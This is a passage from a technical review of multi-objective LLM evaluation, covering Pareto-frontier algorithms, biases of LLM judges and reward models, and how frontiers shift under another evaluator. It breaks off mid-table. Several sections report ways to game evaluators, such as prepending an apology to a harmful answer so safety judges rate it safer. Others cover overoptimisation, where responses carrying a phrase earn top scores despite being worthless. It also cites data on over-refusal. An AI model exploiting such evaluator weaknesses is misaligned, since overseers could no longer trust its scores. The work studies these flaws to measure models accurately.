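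The algorithm assumes a Bradley–Terry model for each objective. Model i has a hidden score θᵢᵣ on objective r, and people prefer it to model j with probability σ(θᵢᵣ − θⱼᵣ), where σ is the function used in training reward models. Estimating all the hidden scores is unnecessary. A model's Borda score on an objective is its average probability of winning against all the other models:

bᵢᵣ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ over j ≠ i of σ(θᵢᵣ − θⱼᵣ)

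where K is the number of models. A higher hidden score always means a higher Borda score, so the frontier is the same in both. The researcher can estimate bᵢᵣ by matching model i with randomly chosen opponents and counting its wins.

Shan and colleagues use a strict form of dominance, in which a model leaves the frontier only if another model beats it on every objective. If two models score (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), the second is dominated under the usual definition but stays on their frontier. They argue that a user who cares only about the tied objective has no reason to discard the second model. The strict form also avoids some of the extra assumptions that ties on a single objective would require.

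Each model has a classification gap, which measures how easy its status is to establish. For a dominated model i, the gap is

Δᵢ = max over j of [ min over r of (bⱼᵣ − bᵢᵣ) ]

A model with win rates of 0.50 and 0.53 has a gap of 0.02 if its only rival has rates of 0.60 and 0.55. A frontier model's gap depends on two quantities for each rival j. The first is the frontier model's largest lead over j on any objective, which proves that j doesn't dominate it. The second is j's largest lead over the frontier model (zero if j never leads) plus the margin by which j is dominated (zero if it isn't). The gap is the smallest of these quantities across all rivals. Including the second quantity keeps a frontier model under study while the algorithm may still need it to show that another model is dominated.

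The algorithm works in phases:

1. In phase m, it brings every undecided model up to the same number of comparisons on each objective. This number roughly quadruples from one phase to the next.
2. It calculates the estimated frontier and gaps of the undecided models.
3. If the largest gap exceeds about 2^(1−m), it settles that model's status, accepting it if it is on the estimated frontier and rejecting it otherwise.
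4. It recalculates the gaps and repeats step 3 until no gap is large enough, then starts the next phase. It stops when one model is left, which it accepts.

Removed models stay in the pool of opponents, because otherwise the meaning of an average win rate would change during the experiment.

For a chosen error rate δ, the algorithm stops and returns exactly the right frontier with probability at least 1 − δ, provided every gap is positive. The proof shows that, with at least this probability, every estimated win rate stays within a margin ρ of its true value in every phase. The estimated difference between two win rates is then off by at most 2ρ. The algorithm acts only on gaps above 4ρ, so any model it rejects as dominated is in fact dominated. A longer argument covers the models it accepts. For d objectives, the number of comparisons grows roughly as d × Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ², so halving all the gaps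 quadruples the number of comparisons. Shan and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with the same guarantee can use far fewer comparisons.

They tested it on three logs of human votes, with δ = 0.05 and 100 trials on each, and compared it with three baselines that sample uniformly.

| Dataset | Models | Objectives | Logged records | Frontier members | Comparisons used by VB-EGE | Comparisons used by baselines |
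|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-140K | 35 | 5 | 73,135 | 3 | 86.8 million | 16.5 to 301 times as many |
| Search-Arena-24K | 8 | 9 | 4,305 | 5 | 124.3 million | 1.2 to 15.2 times as many |
| VisionArena-Battle | 12 | 8 | 23,458 | 3 | 8.8 million | 1.7 to 28.6 times as many |

Every method found the log's frontier in every trial. On code, mathematics and instruction-following, the Arena-140K frontier consists of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o and a preview of Grok 3. The frontier on all five objectives is the same, but the one on general prompts, code and mathematics contains only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The votes go up to July 2025, so they don't cover current models.

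The algorithm used far more comparisons than the logs contain because it drew votes with replacement. The trials therefore measure how quickly it finds the frontier of a fixed log, which may differ from the frontier that unlimited new votes would give. The difference could be large for Search-Arena-24K. It averages about 17 records for each pair of models and objective, so a win rate against seven opponents has a standard error of at least about 0.04, while the smallest classification gap is 0.0046. Resampling the log millions of times can resolve that gap within the log, but it gives little evidence about which model people prefer.

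The treatment of ties can also change the frontier. The main experiments discard votes for "tie" and "both bad", which make up 27.5% of the relevant Arena-140K records. Counting each as half a win adds a fourth model, MiniMax-M1, to the frontier. Under a fitted statistical model of ties, MiniMax-M1 joins and ChatGPT-4o drops out. The frontiers of the other two datasets stay the same, but confirming the VisionArena frontier under the fitted tie model takes 54 times as many comparisons.

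Users may not need an exact frontier. Saerens and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Auer and colleagues that may also return models within a set distance of the frontier. This avoids using millions of votes to resolve differences too small to matter.

### Comparing whole distributions

Average scores can hide that a model does very well on some tasks and badly on others. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) compares the distributions of classifiers' results over many data sets. One distribution stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as much expected utility under every utility function in a stated class. The paper checks this relation with a linear program and uses the program's optimal value as the statistic for a significance test. Like dominance between families, the relation leaves some pairs unranked, so the result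 is a partial order.

### Precision without accuracy

More data doesn't correct a biased evaluator. Suppose a judge overrates one model's harmlessness by 0.03 on average. With 300 yes-or-no prompts, the 95% interval is about ±0.057 and will usually contain the true score. With 30,000 prompts, the interval shrinks to about ±0.006 around the wrong value, so it will almost always exclude the true score. Resampling can't reveal the error either, because every resample reuses the same verdicts. Zeng and colleagues therefore needed a separate check on their safety scores, so they compared 513 of the automated judgments with human labels and with a second judge.

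## Judge errors that vary along the frontier

A biased judge can still compare models correctly if it makes the same error on all of them. Adding 0.03 to every model's harmlessness score moves the whole frontier up without changing which models dominate which.

An error that varies between models is more serious. Suppose a model at (0.60, 0.60) dominates one at (0.55, 0.55), and a judge overrates the second model's helpfulness by 0.1 because its answers are longer. The second model now appears at (0.65, 0.55), and neither model dominates the other. If the judge also overrated its harmlessness by 0.1, the worse model would appear to dominate the better one.

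Errors like these are likely within a family because changing the tradeoff also changes the style of the answers. As harmlessness gets more weight, answers tend to first gain warnings and hedges, then become short refusals, as the MAESTRO model's answers about hunting did. In a pool of commercial models, length and formatting can differ too. Each of these features leads judge models to make systematic errors.

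### How a judge flattens a frontier

The simplest judge labels each answer valid or invalid, and two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid answers it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid answers it rejects. If a model's true share of valid answers is g, the judge accepts a share

p = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

The second term counts the invalid answers that the judge accepts by mistake. If the judge's TPR and TNR are the same for two models, the measured difference between them is (TPR + TNR − 1) times the true difference.

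*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured these rates for 14 judge models. The judges checked feedback that language models had written on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, differences shrink to 0.21 times their true size. Models with true valid rates of 0.9 and 0.5 appear at 0.939 and 0.855. Their order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.084, and a researcher would need about 12 times as many prompts to detect it with the same confidence.

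Flattening preserves dominance but, like any change of scale, changes what preference weights mean. If this judge scores only harmlessness and the helpfulness scores are exact, family A's harmlessness scores appear as 0.79, 0.88 and 0.94. A user who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally would then choose (0.9, 0.2) instead of (0.6, 0.6).

The sum of the two rates therefore matters more for comparing models than either rate alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR of the 14 judges (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%), and Jain and colleagues cite it as a strong model that struggles as a judge. But its factor is 0.37, so it would preserve more of the difference between two models than a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%.

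This all assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose two models have true valid rates of 0.8 and 0.7, and the judge accepts 96% of valid answers from both. If it rejects half of the first model's invalid answers but only a quarter of the second's, perhaps because the second model's mistakes are more fluent, the models' measured valid rates are 0.868 and 0.897, and the worse model ranks first.

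*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests whether the rates are stable in practice. It uses questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and calculates J = TPR + TNR − 1 separately for two models.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 12B | J for Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
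| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the two models could be due to chance in mathematics but were far too large for that in biology, where Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3's answers were almost unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Both judges showed the same pattern, so it can't be explained by one judge coming from the same family as one of the models.

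### Credit for refusals

Refusals are a likely source of uneven errors because their number usually rises steadily from one end of a helpfulness–harmlessness frontier to the other. In this invented example, a judge of helpfulness gives each refusal 0.3 more than it deserves:

| Harmlessness | Refusal rate | True helpfulness | Measured helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
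| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

True helpfulness falls by 0.50 from the first model to the last, but measured helpfulness falls by only 0.32, so the measured scores understate how much helpfulness is lost for added safety. A user who weights helpfulness and safety equally should be indifferent between the last two models, but the one that refuses most ranks higher on the measured scores.

The same credit can make one model falsely appear to dominate another, or hide dominance that exists. A rival that never refuses and scores (0.40, 0.85), with helpfulness first, is truly incomparable with the last model, but the last model appears to dominate it on the judge's scores. Another rival at (0.40, 0.95) truly dominates the last model, but the two appear incomparable on the judge's scores.

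*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) provides evidence that judges do give such credit. It uses 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous responses to their prompt and vote for the better one. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. The paper distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite harm or legality, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news.

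| Measure | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of ordinary responses | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Win rate of ethical refusals | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Win rate of technical refusals | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Adjusted penalty for an ethical refusal (points) | 32 | 12 | 23 |
| Adjusted penalty for a technical refusal (points) | 20 | 20 | 29 |

The adjusted penalties come from regressions that account for the response's length, its similarity to the prompt, and whether the opposing response was a refusal. Both judges were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but not towards technical ones. This suggests that the judges reward the stated ethical reason, and Pasch attributes the leniency to their safety training.

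The raw win rates exaggerate the gap because the judges declared far fewer ties than users did. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score below ordinary responses by 0.23 with users, 0.10 with GPT-4o and 0.17 with Llama. The undeserved credit is about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Llama, well under the 0.3 in the example. A credit of 0.13 would raise the last model's helpfulness from 0.30 to 0.38. Both judges date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Some refusals may also be mislabeled, because the labels come from a classifier with 88% accuracy that Pasch built for an earlier study, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025).

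Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. For a frontier, that depends on what the axis measures. A judge asked which response is better overall may reasonably prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. But if harmlessness has its own axis, scoring the refusal as more helpful because it is harmless counts its harmlessness twice.

The effect of a refusal on users also varies. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) estimated it from logs of real conversations by comparing nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 percentage points in the share of users who sent another message after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance.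 A judge that deducted the same amount for every refusal would therefore still make errors that varied across a family if some models refused flatly and others offered partial help.

A simple safeguard is to report the refusal rate next to the helpfulness score, because judges seem much better at recognising refusals than at grading quality. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on which translations and summaries were refusals (a kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but only coarsely on quality. Refusals in open-ended chat may be harder to recognise, since Kireyev's two labelling models agreed on only 89% of responses.

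### Apologies, length and formatting

Judges of safety can rate a response as safer just because it is worded like a refusal. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on responses to 576 safety-related prompts. In one test, they added an apology such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response and left the rest unchanged, even if it was harmful. They then asked the judge whether the original or the altered version was safer, and the correct answer was always a tie.

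Most judges preferred the apology. For GPT-4 Turbo, the altered version's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. Command R had the opposite bias, at −49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

Their second test is closer to a comparison of models. Each pair contained responses from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every response from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points, and by more than 10 for five of the 11 judges. If the effect is proportional to the share of responses with an apology, a family member whose share is 40 percentage points higher than another's could gain up to 6 points. But in practice apologies usually come with refusals, which are often safer. Members that apologise and then comply are the most likely to gain undeserved credit, and they may well lie in the middle of a frontier.

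*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that formatting had a large effect on judges' preferences. Five judges compared pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. They also compared answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no real content. Each bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the markdown or longer version, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

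| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people judged 30 of the pairs to check whether markdown might just be easier to read. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide for most judges. Because the judges also differ in length bias, the choice of judge could tilt a frontier either way. If models at the helpful end give longer answers, Llama would tend to overrate them and Claude to underrate them.

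Reward models have similar weaknesses. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven reward models and 11 prompted or fine-tuned judge models for 12 kinds of bias. For the stylistic biases, they took pairs of responses that people had ranked, added a feature such as length or confident wording to the worse response, and weakened or removed it in the better one. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

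Among the reward models, changes in length overturned 12.5% to 38.2% of correct verdicts, and changes in confidence overturned 6.3% to 28.1%. Safety-trained models may therefore lose points for hedging even when their content is as good. A reward model's accuracy on unaltered pairs is a poor predictor of how well it resists these changes. Two reward models had accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1%, but the changes overturned 11.4% of correct verdicts for one and 23.3% for the other.

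Some of the overturned verdicts reflect instability rather than bias, because the changes also turned wrong verdicts into right ones. For the more resistant of those two reward models, 288 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which shows a strong bias towards the added features.

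Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added positive or negative cues to answers without changing their content, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful or unhelpful. Across seven judges, negative cues lowered scores more than positive cues raised them, so biases in opposite directions may not cancel out. They also trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations to predict which scores a negative cue would lower. On three benchmarks not used to train it, the classifier ranked a random affected case above a random unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a classifier that used only the text. Such a classifier could help find which members of a family a judge scores unreliably, but it requires access to the judge's internals.

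### Judges that share the models' mistakes

A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key, and compared the other models' accuracy under that key with their true accuracy. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

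To see why, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weak model gets 60 right, including five of the 20 that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those five answers wrong, so the model loses five points. On the other 15, both are wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the average in the study, the judge accepts nine of them, and the weak model appears to score 64. A strong model gets 90 right, including 12 of the 20 that the judge gets wrong. It loses 12 points and gains about five, so it appears to score 83. The measured gap between the models is therefore 19 points instead of the true 30.

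In a comparison of quality and price, such a judge would make cheap models look like better value than they are if more expensive models are more accurate. But Kim and colleagues had the judge answer the questions itself, and a judge that reads each model's reasoning before grading it may make different errors.

The judges in the study also significantly overrated some models from their own provider. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, after accounting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company matched on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. If every member of a family comes from one base model, a related judge might raise all their scores by similar amounts, which would leave the family's own frontier intact. The higher scores could still make that family appear to dominate one built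 on a different base. In a pool of models from several providers, the effect could change the frontier.

Self-preference is easy to confuse with a correct preference for better answers. Soumik notes that pairs of Gemini and Claude answers can reveal self-preference only in Gemini and Claude judges, since the pairs contain no answers from other judges' families. On those pairs, judges did not consistently favour their own family. Soumik later added pairs with answers from every judge's family.

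None of these studies compared a judge with human judgments at every setting of a trained family. Kim and colleagues cover the widest range of real models, but those models differ in accuracy, with no second objective to trade against it. Jain and colleagues had human labels for six models, and Fiedler had known answers for two. The studies of refusals, apologies and formatting each measure how strongly a judge reacts to one feature, so applying them to a frontier means inferring the judge's error from how much that feature varies between members of the family.

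### Corrections and the error rates they need

Length control estimates what a judge's verdicts would have been if the two responses had been equally long, usually with a regression. This can remove too much of the length effect. In Pasch's data, a response one standard deviation longer than average had a win rate about 11 points higher with users, 6 points higher with GPT-4o and 14 points higher with Llama. Users liked length more than GPT-4o did, so removing the whole effect would move GPT-4o's scores further from the users' votes. Length control also doesn't fix refusal credit, which remains in Pasch's penalties after they are adjusted for length. A refusal is short because it leaves out the answer, so it is unclear what a refusal of "equal length" would mean.

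Better prompts can improve a judge without making its errors uniform along the frontier. Soumik asked judges to reason step by step, score five criteria and compare each pair of answers in both orders. Agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could be due to chance. These averages don't show whether the remaining errors are equally common for short and long answers, or for models that refuse often and models that refuse rarely.

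Panels of judges help when their members have different biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two preferred opposite positions in a pair. The panel was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it. Panels can't remove errors that all their members share. In the study by Jain and colleagues, more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

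Jain and colleagues also tried a veto, in which four of the 14 judges were enough to reject a comment. The largest error in any model's estimated valid rate was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote on the same data. But the veto's TPR was 95.5% and its TNR 30.9%, which gives a factor of 0.26, so it would still shrink the measured difference between two models by about three quarters. Choosing four as the threshold also required human labels.

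In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much reformatting an answer moves a judge's scores, then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that reformatting will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen limit. With four judges on a benchmark of 500 questions, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

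This method limits the effect of a bias but does not correct its direction, because pulling every score towards the same value compresses a tilted frontier and leaves it tilted. The guarantee also covers only the dataset and the kinds of change that the researchers tested. It is formally defined for changes that each affect one answer, whereas a wordier model in a family differs from the others in nearly all its answers.

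Human labels can correct the direction of a bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating TPR and TNR on a small human-labelled sample and solving the flattening formula for g:

g = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With rates of 0.96 and 0.25, this correction turns 0.939 and 0.855 back into 0.9 and 0.5. But dividing by 0.21 also multiplies any error in p by almost five.

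Applying the same correction to every model can make a comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between models. In the earlier example, models with true rates of 0.8 and 0.7 appeared at 0.868 and 0.897 because the judge caught a larger share of the first model's mistakes. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for the second model gives 0.56 and 0.70, which increases the worse model's lead from 0.03 to 0.14. Fiedler found a real case of this in the MMLU-Pro data, where a shared correction gave a negative estimate with high confidence for a difference that was truly positive.

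Jain and colleagues extend the correction to many judges and models at once, using human labels for a few models to predict the valid rates of the rest. They acknowledge that a constant TPR and TNR across models is a strong assumption, but report that the maximum error falls to 1.2 percentage points when they calibrate on five models. With six models in total, that leaves one to test each time, so the figure is an average over single-model tests. Five of the six had nearly the same valid rate, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's rate as the median of the other five would give an average error of about 1.8 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work across a frontier where valid rates range from 90% to 50%.

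It is safer to label some answers from every model in the family. Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before sharing a correction, and tests an alternative called PPI++. PPI++ starts with a model's average human label and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average score on new answers and its average score on the labelled ones. Because the labelled answers come from the model being evaluated, the estimate isn't harmed if the judge treats another model differently. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with poor judges.

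Constrained maximum likelihood makes better use of a small number of human labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together by finding the values that best fit all the human and judge labels. They keep each error rate within a range calculated from the human-labelled answers, which prevents implausible estimates when there are few such answers. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both versions assume that the answers with and without human labels come from the same model. Borrowing the ranges from another member of the family would again require assuming that error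 rates are stable.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a condition that researchers can check for each model in a family. After they use human labels to convert judge scores into predicted human scores, the average prediction for a model is unbiased only if the prediction errors on its answers average zero. This is less demanding than requiring equal TPR and TNR, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. The check requires human labels for each model's answers. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, 100 labelled answers give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08, so detecting biases larger than that at eleven settings would take 1,100 labels.

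With fewer labels, it seems sensible to start at the two ends of the frontier, where length, hedging and refusal rates probably differ most. This could miss a bias that is largest in the middle, such as the judge giving credit to answers that apologise and then comply.

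## Re-scoring the same models with another evaluator

Labelling every model's answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often store the outputs and have a second evaluator grade them instead. They then check whether the same models are on the frontier, whether the families come in the same order, and whether the frontier has the same shape. Because the outputs are identical, any change comes from the evaluators. Training new models with the second evaluator is a different test, because the outputs change too.

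Some of the change may be noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' stored answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of the judging instructions, then reran each version unchanged. Rerunning the default version moved the overall score by only about one point but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. With a version that prioritised accuracy, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in the reruns, yet the overall score barely moved. Researchers therefore need to rerun the first evaluator to tell how much of a disagreement is due to the second.

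Disagreement between evaluators doesn't show which one is right, and both may be wrong. Agreement is also limited evidence that they are right, because language models often make the same mistakes. A newer judge isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust improvement.

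### Changes of scale and changes of order

Three models that score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) lie on a straight line, and a user who weights both objectives equally is indifferent between them. Suppose another evaluator reports the square of the second score. The middle model moves to (0.5, 0.25), below the line joining the other two. Its weighted score is 0.25 + 0.25w, with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second. This is always less than the larger of the other two models' scores, w and 1 − w, so no linear weights select it. If the evaluator reports the square root instead, the middle model moves to (0.5, 0.71) and is the best choice for w between 0.37 and 0.59.

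Squaring the scores or taking their square roots preserves their order, so all three models stay on the frontier. But the hypervolume from (0, 0) changes from 0.25 on the original scale to 0.125 with squares and 0.35 with square roots. Whether a frontier "curves inward" or has a "knee" therefore depends partly on the evaluator's scale.

Real judges do use scales differently. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), judge models graded the same responses on numerical scales with different ranges and endpoints, and the average scores differed even after conversion to a common 0–100 scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores for solutions to research-level mathematics problems over most of a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 judges put most of theirs near 10. Scores bunched near the top of the scale would make the top of a frontier look flat and make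 small differences there hard to distinguish from noise.

Researchers can separate rescaling from real disagreement by comparing how the two evaluators rank the models on each objective. If the rankings match on every objective, the dominance relations and the frontier are also the same, and only the scale differs. Reversals between nearly tied models may be noise.

This test has to use the models' average scores, because rescaling the scores of individual responses can change the order of the averages. Suppose one model scores 0.5 on every response and another scores 1 on 40% of responses and 0 on the rest. The first model has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.4, but if the evaluator squares each score before averaging, the second leads by 0.4 to 0.25. Two evaluators can therefore rank every response identically and still differ on which model dominates.

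Spearman's rank correlation is a common measure of agreement, and it is 1 when two evaluators rank the models in the same order. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) note in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* that it ignores differences in scale. It can also be high when individual verdicts are poor. Their 72-billion-parameter judge matched the human choice in only 50% of individual comparisons, but its ranking of 26 models had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking.

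A high rank correlation between two evaluators is weak evidence that they agree on the frontier. On a two-objective frontier, the order by helpfulness is the reverse of the order by harmlessness. If the second evaluator swaps two neighbouring models on harmlessness alone, one of them now scores higher on both objectives, and the other drops off the frontier. If it swaps five separate pairs of neighbours on a frontier of eleven models, the rank correlation between the two sets of harmlessness scores is still 0.955, but five of the eleven models are no longer on the frontier.

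Observed correlations can be lower than that. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, replaced its GPT-5.4-mini judge with GPT-5.6-sol and kept the prompt and the responses of 11 models fixed. The two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.91 for calibrated accuracy and 0.66 for recall on answerable questions. Changing the judge can therefore change the models' order along one axis of a plot much more than along the other.

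Rankings can also hold when the judge changes. *Pander Score* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark, replaced either or both of its judges with Claude Sonnet 5 on a sample of responses. No statistically significant ordering of two models reversed, although some differences stopped being significant. A swap between nearly tied models matters little in a ranking on one quality like this, but on a frontier it could remove a model from the frontier.

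### Three judges on the same answers

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) re-scored a small quality–cost frontier with three judges. Three models had each answered 2,000 benchmark prompts, and DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the stored answers from 0 to 1. No judge came from a company whose model it graded.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Large | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
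| Cost per request (dollars) | 0.000029 | 0.00053 | 0.015 |
| Score from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.798 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Score from GPT-4.1-mini | 0.857 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
| Score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.779 | 0.915 | 0.928 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, so all three models are on the frontier whichever judge is used. The size of the differences varies, however. Mistral leads Llama by 0.125 according to R1, 0.095 according to GPT-4.1-mini and 0.136 according to Claude.

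The shape of the frontier also hardly changes. Moving from Llama to Mistral adds about 3% as much cost as moving from Llama to Gemini, and gives 91% of the quality gain by R1's scores, 89% by GPT-4.1-mini's and 91% by Claude's. The judges' average scores therefore differ by little more than a linear change of scale.

The judges disagree much more on individual prompts. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude each picked the same best model as R1 on only about half of the prompts. Differences in the judges' scoring scales don't explain this disagreement. Averaging the three judges' scores shrank the typical gap between models by 30%, and standardising the scores first or combining them in more elaborate ways recovered at most three percentage points of that loss.

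Agreement on the full ranking rises with the gap between models, which supports Taberner-Miller's argument that the disagreements cluster on prompts where the models are nearly tied and so matter little. But GPT-4.1-mini agreed with R1 about the best model on 57.5% of the prompts with the smallest gaps and on 56.3% of those with the largest. A likely reason is that many large gaps come from Llama doing badly while the other two models remain close.

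The paper also trains a router separately on each judge's scores. Regret is the quality lost by not choosing the best model for each prompt. Compared with random routing, the router lowered regret by 52% with R1 as the judge, 54% with GPT-4.1-mini and 61% with Claude. The router did better than random routing with all three judges, although random routing is an easy baseline.

One comparison in the published averages does change sign when the evaluator changes. Picking the model that R1 scores highest on each prompt gives an average of 0.966 by R1's own scores, compared with 0.935 for always using Gemini. It also costs less, because Gemini is the most expensive model, so by R1's scores it dominates always using Gemini. With GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator, R1's picks average 0.955 and Gemini 0.964. With Claude, the averages are 0.923 and 0.928. R1's picks are therefore cheaper but worse by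 both evaluators' scores, and neither option dominates.

Whichever judge makes the picks, the other two score them below Gemini alone. This is partly due to the upward bias, described earlier, from choosing and scoring on the same data. Ties may also contribute if they go to weaker models. Even when the ranking of models is stable across judges, a system built on one judge's individual verdicts may score lower with another.

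### Held-out reward models

When researchers train a family of models against an evaluator, re-scoring also tests whether the models improved on the objective or only on that evaluator's measure of it. Lee and colleagues ran this test for harmlessness and helpfulness, re-scoring the outputs of all their methods with one held-out reward model per objective.

MAESTRO still had the outermost frontier on both dialogue datasets, while RiC fell far behind. Lee and colleagues suggest that RiC depends most on the training reward models because it learns to match target scores from them. But under those reward models, RiC already had the lowest hypervolume of five methods on the BeaverTails version of this task. So the test is better evidence that RiC's disadvantage grew than that its rank changed. The held-out results are plots without hypervolumes, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

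In this test, as described earlier, the training reward model also scored refusals to discuss yogurt above zero, while the held-out one scored them below. The difference in sign alone proves little, because reward-model scores have no natural zero. The shape of the frontiers is stronger evidence. On HH-RLHF, a dataset that includes many harmless questions, putting more weight on harmlessness in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's frontier lowered both held-out scores, including the one for harmlessness.

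It is debatable which reward model measures harmlessness better. Discussing yogurt and refusing to discuss it are both harmless, so an evaluator of harmlessness alone should arguably score them equally. The training reward model may score refusals too highly, while the held-out one may penalize unhelpfulness as if it were harm. Human labels could settle this, but only after someone decides what the harmlessness axis should measure.

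Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusing is the right response. That makes sense for comparing training methods, but the HH-RLHF result may matter more for choosing an assistant, since users ask many harmless questions.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation happens when training or selection keeps raising an evaluator's score after true quality has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the pattern for reward models in 2022. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the following sign of it, where Ĵ is the average score from the evaluator, J is the average quality according to an independent measure, and t counts steps of optimisation:

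Ĵ(t + 1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t + 1) < J(t)

This can happen without any training under best-of-n selection, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. In an invented example, 99% of a model's responses have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless but contain a phrase that makes the evaluator score them 1.

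| Responses drawn | Chance of returning a worthless one | Average evaluator score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
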